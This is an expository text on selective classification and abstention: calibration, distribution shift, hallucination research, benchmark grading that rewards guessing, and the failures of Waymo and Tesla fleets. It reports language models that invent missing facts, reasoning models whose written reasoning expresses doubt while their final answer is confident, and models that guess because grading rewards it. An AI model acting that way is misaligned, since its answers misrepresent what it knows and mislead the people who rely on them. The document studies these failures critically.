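In the earlier example of selective risk, the classifier would have got three of ten inputs wrong. Its rejection rule was the best possible, because rejecting two inputs removed two errors and rejecting five removed all three. In general, a classifier with accuracy a can answer at most a share a of its inputs without error. If it has to answer a larger share c, its accuracy on those inputs is at most a/c. With a = 70% and c = 80%, that is 87.5%, or seven right answers out of eight.

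Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap. If the rule in the example had rejected two right answers instead, its accuracy on the other eight would have been 62.5%, a gap of 25 percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot average the gap over all acceptance rates to describe a classifier with one number.

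They trace the gap to five sources. The first is ambiguity, which adds to the gap because the ideal rule uses hindsight. If one in ten brown puddles that look alike is too deep to cross, the ideal rule rejects only that one, but no real rule can pick it out from photographs. The second is a model too simple for its task, and the third is a model that ranks its answers badly, so that it keeps confident mistakes and rejects right answers. The fourth is the error that a small held-out sample adds to the threshold, and the fifth is imperfect training and distribution shift. More field data reduces the sampling error and may help a larger model rank its answers better, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity.

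Rabanser and Papernot state that the sum of these sources is an upper limit on the gap, but their formulas don't guarantee this. For example, a classifier might always answer "yes" and be right on 80% of one half of the inputs and none of the other half. If its rule accepts 40% of all inputs, all from the half it gets wrong, the gap is 100 percentage points, but the formulas add up to only 80. The list is still a good guide to what developers should check, and the mistake doesn't affect the experiments, which measure the gap itself.

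### Better probabilities in the same order

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct. Large networks are often overconfident, and the usual remedy is temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by the same number, T, before the conversion. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and developers choose the T that best fits held-out data.

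This hardly changes the ranking. With two classes, the order stays the same, so the system rejects the same inputs at any acceptance rate. With three or more classes, two inputs can change places. In one of Rabanser and Papernot's examples, a network's top probabilities for two inputs are 57.6% and 51.2%, and a T of 3 changes them to 41.1% and 42.8%. Such swaps require finely balanced scores, and they made little difference in the experiments.

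Rabanser gives figures for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The calibration error in this table is the average difference between confidence and accuracy.

| Network | Confidence score | Gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Top probability | 0.086 | 0.142 |
| Small | With temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 |
| Small | Average of five networks | 0.065 | 0.019 |
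| WideResNet-50 | Top probability | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| WideResNet-50 | With temperature scaling | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| WideResNet-50 | Average of five networks | 0.026 | 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but about 1% of the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap by about a quarter, because their predictions differ on some inputs and the average is less confident there. Moving to the larger network reduced the gap more than either method.

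Calibration is still useful, because Chow's rule compares the probability of an error with a ratio of costs, and a developer who uses it needs roughly correct probabilities. Temperature scaling can help set the threshold correctly, but it gives almost no help in deciding which inputs to reject first.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested a small language model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. A question counted as noisier when people and language models agreed less on its answer. The gap was 0.018 on the least noisy quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Some of the noisy questions are probably just difficult, so ambiguity may not account for the whole difference. On the full exam, the gap was 0.107 for this model and 0.082 for a version with 12 billion parameters.

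### Confidence under distribution shift

All of these tests used inputs similar to the training data. To study the effect of a shift away from that data, Rabanser and Papernot began with a toy problem called two moons, in which a classifier separates points in two interlocking crescents. They trained it on the original crescents, then slanted, rotated or moved the test points without changing their labels. Some points from one crescent then landed far inside the region the classifier assigned to the other, so it misclassified them with high confidence.

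The same thing happened with photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small images, and CIFAR-10C contains copies of its test images with 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, blur and electronic noise, at five levels of severity. Averaged over all acceptance rates, the gap between the classifier's accuracy and the ideal was 0.4 percentage points on clean images and 10.6 points at the highest level of damage. The classifier's lower overall accuracy on damaged images can't explain the larger gap by itself, because the ideal is calculated using that same lower accuracy.

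A more realistic test used tissue slides from Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset. The gap was 0.081 on slides from hospitals that had contributed training data and wider on slides from a hospital that had not, so confidence was less reliable on the unfamiliar hospital's slides, where a system needs it most.

A system can instead measure how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from the training examples in the network's internal representation. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared this distance with ordinary confidence as a way to detect errors on CIFAR-10. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, confidence ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 92% of the time, and distance 82%. With 250 held-out images, no distance threshold could be certified to keep the selective risk (the error rate on accepted inputs) below 5%. *ShiftGuard* tested only clean, familiar images,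 with one network trained once. The result suggests that detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting likely errors are separate tasks, and that a score that suits one may do badly at the other.

### Collecting examples of things to reject

If confidence fails on unfamiliar inputs, developers could try training on some. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich trained a classifier on labelled images and on a large, varied set of unrelated images. The training target for the unrelated images was an equal probability for every class, so the classifier learned to be unsure about images that belonged to none of its classes. They then tested it on kinds of images that were in neither set.

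Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold for a CIFAR-10 classifier to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images. That threshold also flagged about 35% of the familiar images with ordinary training, and about 10% with outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, false alarms fell from about 63% to about 39%. Training on the extra images therefore helped the networks reject some kinds of image they had never seen. But the choice of extra images mattered, because, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned, a network trained to reject simple random noise may memorise that noise and learn little about other outliers.

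Near misses, unfamiliar images that resemble the training classes, are a harder test. OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark by Jingyang Zhang and colleagues, scores them separately from images that look quite different. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so a coin flip gets 50%. With 200 classes of ImageNet as the familiar data and the other 800 as examples to reject, outlier exposure raised the score for near misses from about 83% to 85% and slightly lowered the score for more distant images. The near-miss score rose more on CIFAR-10, from about 88% to 95%, but the examples to reject came from the same collection as some of the test images.

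It can therefore help a fleet operator to collect examples the model should reject, especially ones that closely resemble inputs it should accept. Ordinary outlier exposure would probably catch a muddy lens, but a million unrelated pictures would do little to help with a deep flood, which is a near miss of this kind. The impossibility theorems apply to learners that see only familiar inputs, so training on collected examples can get around them, but only for hazards that resemble those examples.

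### Groups that lose from abstention

Abstaining can lower a system's average error rate while making it less accurate on a rare group. Erik Jones and colleagues found this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), which used five datasets of images and text. In the training data for one of them, a set of bird photographs, nearly all the waterbirds appear in front of water and nearly all the landbirds in front of land. A classifier can therefore do well by relying on the background, but it will then be confidently wrong about a waterbird in front of land.

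In a hypothetical test, the common group contains 900 birds on their usual background, the rare group contains 100 birds on the other background, and the system rejects the 300 inputs it is least confident about.

| | Common group | Rare group | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors if it answers everything | 45 (5%) | 55 (55%) | 100 (10%) |
| Answers after rejecting 300 inputs | 650 | 50 | 700 |
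| Errors among those answers | 5 (0.8%) | 30 (60%) | 35 (5%) |

With a stricter confidence threshold, the average error rate halves, but the error rate in the rare group rises from 55% to 60%. Most mistakes in the common group have low confidence, so the stricter threshold removes them. In the rare group, the background favours the wrong answer. The classifier has low confidence there when the bird's own features roughly balance the background, and many of those answers are right, so rejecting them leaves the confident mistakes.

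Jones and colleagues proved that if confidence in a group follows a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution, a stricter threshold raises the group's accuracy when that accuracy is above 50% and lowers it when it is below. The system in the table would meet a guarantee on average selective risk if the target were 6%.

They also found that abstaining helped all the groups when they first trained models to have similar accuracy on every group. That training needs examples from the rare group, labeled by group. Recordings of deep floods might therefore both improve a driving system's answers and make its confidence a better guide to when it should stop.

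### Language models and unanswerable questions

Language models have learned from far more data than any driving system, so they are a good test of whether volume alone teaches a model to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or leave out something essential. For example, a user says that a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. This is the same kind of ambiguity as the brown water, because more training data would not reveal this dog's weight.

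The team also made mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. A smaller language model judged whether each response abstained, and counted a caveat or a request for more information as abstaining. Its verdicts matched those of human judges 88% of the time, so small measured differences between models are unreliable.

Model size had almost no effect on abstention, with Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstaining about equally well on average. More accurate models didn't reliably abstain better either. They did on grade-school mathematics problems with missing information, but on questions about events after their training data ended, they tended to abstain less often when abstaining was correct.

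Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, which had the same architecture and original training data. The reasoning versions solved more problems, but their rate of correct abstention was 24% lower on average. They often invented the missing information. They sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer, much as the driving models that Wagner and colleagues tested described one action and planned another. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

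Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention after each stage of training in Tülu 3, a series of open models. Imitating good answers and then learning from people's preferences improved abstention in most situations, but the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made it worse. Abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply during the imitation stage. The researchers suspect that the examples used in that stage included few such questions and suggest adding more, which would be a targeted collection of cases to reject.

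The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's are much more capable, so the absolute scores are out of date. The paired comparisons are still good evidence that the type of training can matter more than size, but not that reasoning must reduce abstention. Varying how long OpenAI's o1 reasoned gave mixed results, and an instruction describing when not to answer improved both ordinary and reasoning models without making them refuse many answerable questions.

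### Facts seen once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation for confident mistakes, based on how models learn from text and how developers grade them afterwards.

The first part is the birthday result mentioned earlier, in which the share of facts seen exactly once sets a minimum error rate. That share is roughly the share of future questions whose answer the model has never seen, according to the Good-Turing estimate. If the text nearly always gives a date, a model that imitates it will give one too, and on those questions it will be wrong 364 times in 365.

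For N training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ share of singletons − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It compares how much probability the model gives to the statements it favours with how often those statements occur in real text. With 100 million examples, a singleton share of 20% and a δ of zero, the lower bound on the error rate is 18%. With a million examples it is only about 8%, because the third term is larger. The paper also describes a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton share, so the bound is nearly as tight as possible.

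The proof turns the language model into a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones, minus small corrections. For unseen birthdays, the classifier can't do much better than guessing.

How fast more text reduces the singleton share depends on the tail of the distribution of facts, and the new text also adds new singletons. But a model could avoid all these errors without more text by answering "I don't know" about anyone it hasn't read about, which would make δ large. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. The bound applies to models trained only to predict text, because that training pushes δ towards zero. Later training can raise δ. GPT-4,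 for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

The bound also doesn't cover what a model can work out. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, from which this argument developed, defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training text could produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version drops the definition, but its bound still concerns facts without a pattern.

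### Grading that rewards a guess

The second part of the argument is that models continue to guess after further training because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always at least as good. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit for abstaining, but possibly less than for a fair answer with mistakes.

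"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is above t. A wrong answer loses nine points when t = 90% and three when t = 75% (the paper mistakenly gives two). This scoring applies Chow's rule to an exam. Stating the threshold in the question lets a model adjust to it and lets testers check whether the model becomes more cautious as t rises.

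Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software and automatic tests check the result. They argue that a separate test of hallucination would have little influence if the other benchmarks still rewarded guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, agrees that grading without penalties gives models and their developers a reason to attempt every question. But it distinguishes factual questions, on which a model should never make something up, from tasks such as coding, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. This seems right when a failed attempt does little harm and is easy to detect, but a wrong repair that passes the tests is harder to detect, which makes it more like a made-up fact.

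Another objection is commercial. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that users would abandon a chatbot that often said it didn't know, and that estimating uncertainty well would make each answer more expensive. If so, changing the benchmarks wouldn't be enough, because developers would still have reasons to reward confident answers. Kalai and colleagues' proof also shows which behaviour scores best on a test, but not how much benchmark scores influence what developers reward in training.

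Access to a search engine reduces the number of facts a model lacks, but the usual grading still favours a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

### The spread among leading models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests models on 6,000 factual questions in six subject areas and penalises wrong answers. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining counts as zero. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers, rather than abstentions, among the questions a tested model did not answer correctly.

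That rate varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). It reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Kalai and Nachum had published their argument at OpenAI 14 months earlier, so knowing about the incentive evidently was not enough to remove the behaviour.

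Different tests can give very different results for the same family of models. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first listed GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% in its launch post, then changed it to 2% about three hours later. OpenAI also changed the rate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. These figures can't be compared with the 59%, which comes from a later version and a test designed to find questions that models can't answer.

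The volume of training data probably doesn't explain the spread. All these developers train on enormous amounts of text, and two models from the same company differ by a factor of almost three. A more accurate model also isn't necessarily more likely to decline questions it would get wrong. On a results page that includes GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 67% right answers and an overall score of 43. This implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, which is nearly three quarters of those it didn't get right. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has the lowest hallucination rate on the page, at 1%, but a model that refused every question would score 0% on this measure.

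Changing the threshold alone can produce a spread this wide. Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. With a low threshold, it answers 80, 50 correctly and 30 wrongly. Its hallucination rate is 30 out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 60%. With a high threshold, it answers 42 and gets two wrong, so the rate is 2 out of 60, or about 3%. The higher threshold loses ten right answers and avoids 28 wrong ones, but the model hasn't learned any new facts or ranked its answers any better. Rewards that penalise mistakes more heavily could cause such a change, which fits the argument about grading.

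But the spread can't show that rewards are the cause. Developers don't publish enough about their data and rewards to rule out other differences, such as the number of examples where the right response is to abstain. Each model's rate also covers only the questions that model failed to answer correctly, so the sets of questions differ, and the models ran at different effort settings. A proper experiment would be to train copies of one model on the same text with different penalties for wrong answers, then compare their accuracy at every acceptance rate. If the copies differed only in their thresholds, the selective classification gap would stay the same.

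A model with a low rate on factual questions may still fail to reject other cases that it should. Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer that a better-informed model could give, unlike the question about the dog's dose. In *AbstentionBench*, models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never on medical questions that lacked essential details about the patient.

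## What deployed vehicle fleets have shown

Vehicle fleets have collected far more field data than any experiment has used, and they must handle or reject every case they encounter. Their records show how well driving systems perform on average and which kinds of cases still cause problems after hundreds of millions of miles.

### Tesla's ten billion miles

In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that safe unsupervised driving needed "roughly 10 billion miles of training data", because reality has "a super long tail of complexity". According to Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk*, he was replying to a post about the gap between demonstrations and finished products. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) says the discussion was about NVIDIA's plans, and interprets the remark as a way of suggesting that NVIDIA is years behind.

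It is still a forecast we can check, and it replaced an earlier one. Teslamagz, a fan site, reports that Musk had said for years that broad regulatory approval would require about 6 billion miles. By January, Tesla's cars had already driven more than 7 billion.

These miles come from Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes while the car's owner watches and takes over if necessary. The yearly figures up to 2025 are from Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026).

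| Period | Supervised miles | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6 million | 6 million |
| 2022 | 80 million | 86 million |
| 2023 | 670 million | 756 million |
| 2024 | 2.25 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2025 | 4.25 billion | 7.3 billion |
| January to early May 2026 | about 2.8 billion | 10.0 billion |

The total passed 10 billion miles in early May. Carscoops puts it at 10.03 billion, including 3.7 billion in cities. By then the cars were adding about 29 million miles a day, twice as many as in January, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). If they kept up that pace, the total reached about 16 billion by early December.

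Tesla did not release an unsupervised version to owners after passing the threshold, and Carscoops saw no sign that one was close. But Tesla does run a driverless taxi service, and in July its head of AI reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). That is too little driving to show much about safety. An average American driver has a major collision about every 660,000 miles, according to Tesla's safety page, and so would have a 56% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one.

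On 2 December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether the total included supervised miles. Its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was then operating in Austin and Dallas. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had already opened an investigation into the Cybercab, one day after its launch in Austin.

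The crash record of these taxis is limited and disputed. A Chinese news item, Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里* (2026), counts 14 reported crashes in about 800,000 miles in Austin up to February 2026, a rate it puts at about four times the human one. More than half of those miles must have been supervised, since Tesla claimed only 380,000 unsupervised miles five months later. For owners' supervised driving, Tesla reports one major collision every 5.3 million miles. As far as anyone outside Tesla can tell, the 14 crashes were not all major, so the two rates aren't comparable. Critics also object that Tesla defines a crash differently from NHTSA.

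Tesla argues that more miles help because rare situations make driving hard, nobody can list them in advance, and every mile adds more of them to the training data. Tesla's fleet covers about as many miles in a week as Waymo's cars have ever driven without a driver. A hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles would turn up about twice a week among Tesla's cars. Waymo's total grew by roughly two million miles a week between May and August 2026, so its cars would meet the same hazard about once a year.

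Taken literally, Musk's forecast is that ten billion miles are necessary but not sufficient, so Tesla's slow progress since May doesn't refute it. Waymo is a better counterexample, because it was running a driverless service with a small fraction of that mileage. A defender could answer that Musk meant driving anywhere, while Waymo drives only in chosen cities, but then the forecast gives little guidance about what Tesla's cars should be able to do now that they have passed ten billion miles.

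### Waymo's record

By August 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), the company claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road. The falling crash rate is consistent with the cars learning from experience, but better maps, sensors and simulation could also have lowered it.

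Waymo's crash rate is a kind of selective risk, because it covers only the miles the company agreed to drive. Waymo can suspend its service before a storm, while the human figures include people who drove through it. This difference probably explains little of the 82%, since storms make up a small share of driving. But it means the comparison provides no evidence about how the cars would handle a flood.

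In its August account of its methods, Waymo calls it impossible to find every unusual case on the road, so its engineers use closed-loop simulation as well as road data. An AI "critic" looks for bad driving in the millions of miles the cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases.

Waymo also explains there that it added the independent onboard check because a single network that turns pixels into steering commands is hard to inspect. The check is a separate AI-based system that examines every path the main system proposes and blocks any that breaks physical limits or traffic laws, or that risks a collision.

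This is a reject option for actions, and it can work even when the main system is wrong with high confidence. However, it can reject a path only if it detects what is wrong with it. If both systems misclassify a closed lane as open, neither will detect that a path down that lane breaks a rule.

### Why the two fleets are no experiment

Tesla's and Waymo's fleets differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show the effect of data volume alone.

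| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Field data | Over 10 billion supervised miles by May 2026 | Over 200 million driverless miles by August 2026 |
| Who deals with a failure | Usually the owner at the wheel | Remote staff and roadside crews |
| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, lidar and radar |
| Maps | Ordinary navigation maps | Detailed maps of the service area |
| Where the cars drive | Wherever their owners go | 15 metropolitan areas |

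If Waymo's cars avoid more pedestrians at night, the reason could be lidar, familiar streets or better training, and the crash figures don't show how much each contributes.

Human supervision makes Tesla's and Waymo's crash rates especially hard to compare. When a Tesla owner brakes just before the car would have hit something, the mile counts as safe. Tesla's rate of one major collision in 5.3 million miles therefore measures the system and the driver together. A Waymo car that makes the same mistake has no driver to prevent the crash.

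A controlled experiment would train the same design on different amounts of data from one fleet. Waymo's scaling study came fairly close to this in simulation. Comparing crash rates on public roads would require deploying the versions trained on the least data, which nobody would do.

### School buses

Waymo now operates in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that its cars keep encountering situations they have no script for. School buses should not be among these situations, because they run every school day and Waymo's cars had probably encountered a great many in the more than 100 million driverless miles they had covered by December 2025.

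American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop, then drove on too early. A feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles began causing this behaviour after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' actions. The software then sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car moved off.

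Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Its engineers identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then Waymo knew of 12 citations, but no collisions.

Collecting field data helped in this case by exposing within weeks a fault that Waymo's tests had presumably missed. The fault came from a conflict between two sensible aims, staying stopped for a school bus and keeping out of its way, and from a change elsewhere in the software that shifted the balance between them. It did not come from a shortage of school buses in the training data.

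The violations continued. The Robot Report describes a letter in which Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, including one while a student was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that its updates would solve the problem. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after the fix. The district had been documenting these passings and dealing with Waymo directly, so the company had unusually good information about the failure in Austin, but it still had not ended it by January.

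On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, and other reports). The regulator found that most of the reported incidents came after the remedy date of 17 November 2025, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in The Machine Record's register of robot incidents.

The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The first known incident came only eight weeks before the remedy date, while the inquiry came almost 51 weeks after it. At a constant weekly rate, about 86% of the incidents would have come after the fix, so a bare majority would mean that the rate had fallen a great deal. Allowing for the larger fleet would increase the estimated improvement, while allowing for summer holidays, when fewer school buses run, would reduce it. To measure the improvement, NHTSA would need to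 know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period and how many they passed.

### Flooded roads

Before the San Antonio flood accident of 20 April 2026, crews had to pull another empty Waymo car from high water in the city on 4 April, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). By then, Waymo's cars had driven around 170 million miles without a driver.

Waymo's interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from likely floods, and it covered all 3,791 vehicles on the day of the accident. In effect, Waymo moved the decision to reject flooded roads from the car to its service planners, who can make it well only if they know about a flood in advance.

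On 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the weather service had issued a flash flood advisory, and several Waymo cars got stuck. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a trip in which the car carrying Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's videographers, got stuck three times. It first pulled over into a flooded car park, and a remote worker had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally, under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through more easily.

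These failures differ from the one in the recall report. In San Antonio the car detected the water but responded badly. The second time in Atlanta, it apparently either didn't detect the water or took it for something harmless, and more flood recordings could help prevent that. Under the bridge, the car could have got some idea of the depth from the traffic beside it, a clue that photographs of water don't provide.

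Waymo said it would use the event to improve how its cars detect and avoid flash floods. It did not answer the newspaper's question about what a car would do if the water came from a burst main, which weather forecasts can't predict.

According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo had also reduced its fleet before the San Francisco floods of 18 November, but it did not pause the service until about 11 a.m., and some cars still got stuck. Restricting the service reduces the number of cars that encounter a flood, but those still on the road need to be able to recognise it. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA reminded Waymo that it still had to file a description of the permanent remedy, which NHTSA said the company was developing.

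### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo cars had trouble with freeway closures before they carried passengers on freeways. In April 2024, one pulled over in a coned-off area by a ramp to Highway 101 in San Francisco. Other vehicles, some with human drivers, followed it into the closure, and six Waymos got stuck, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). The first car could not turn back because its only other route was the freeway, which it was not allowed to use without a human driver.

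Driverless freeway service in California began in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records 13 cases of cars entering construction zones the following spring. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. According to the report, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

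The company's cars had driven some 170 million miles, but passengers had been able to ride on California freeways for only about half a year, and only a small part of that driving would have been near a closure. The data therefore probably covered freeway roadworks much less well than one would expect from the total mileage.

The 13 cases also occurred on just three days. Waymos all run the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next will probably misread it too, whereas human drivers passing the same cones decide more or less separately. The 13 cases are therefore closer to three independent observations than to 13 when estimating how often the software fails at closures.

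Waymo updated the software of its freeway-capable cars between 16 and 29 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave these zones higher priority than other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo separately made it easier for remote staff to help.

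The failures recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, as Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The department noted that the new incidents followed corrective action after similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction zone incidents, and also stopped its freeway service in other states. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* adds that the company may still test on freeways outside California with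 a human driver.

It is unclear whether the cars in November failed to detect the closure or detected it and drove in anyway. Recordings of more closures would help cars recognise them, but a car that recognises a closed lane and still enters it needs different priorities, as was the case with the school buses.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They can also request confirmation from a remote worker that their plan is safe. Waymo says it introduced these checks during its early deployment, out of caution.

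A car that asks for confirmation is abstaining, and on that day many cars did so at once. Requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and cars waited at junctions with their hazard lights on. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. That is roughly one long stop for every four or five unlit traffic lights the cars crossed, though some of the stops may have happened elsewhere.

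One stopped car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and the fire crew on its way to the burning substation lost several minutes clearing another. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) recounts that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. to say a car was blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m.

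An example shows why this kind of backup fails abruptly. If a fleet has 1,000 cars and each normally asks for help once every ten hours, the staff receive 100 requests an hour on average. If the cars ask independently, more than 130 requests will arrive in fewer than one hour in 500, so enough staff to answer 130 an hour would seem ample.

Now suppose the lights go out and each moving car sends one request an hour. The staff receive 1,000 requests in the first hour and answer 130. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when only about 130 cars are still moving. The other 870 are stopped in the road, and each waits nearly seven hours. Tripling the staff would still leave about 610 cars waiting.

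The staff can keep up in normal conditions because requests from different cars are nearly independent, so the total stays fairly steady. A power cut can overwhelm them by causing every car to send a request at the same moment. An insurer faces the same problem if it sells flood cover to every house in one valley. A test that measured only the average acceptance rate would not have revealed this problem.

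Chow's rule weighs the harm of a rejection against the harm of an error. A rejection does little harm when a remote worker answers in seconds, but it means a blocked junction when hundreds of cars are already in the queue. The rule therefore suggests that a car should accept a somewhat greater risk of error before asking for help when the queue is long.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This information also makes a dark signal easier to interpret, which should reduce both errors and requests for help. However, a car may now cross without asking for help when it needs it, for example when a police officer is directing traffic.

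Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require reserve capacity for remote operations. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon, argues that regulators should now ask for proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports both views. Koopman's demand seems more important, because an earthquake could bring down the phone network. Extra remote workers would not help then, and a car would need to reach a safe stopping place on its own.

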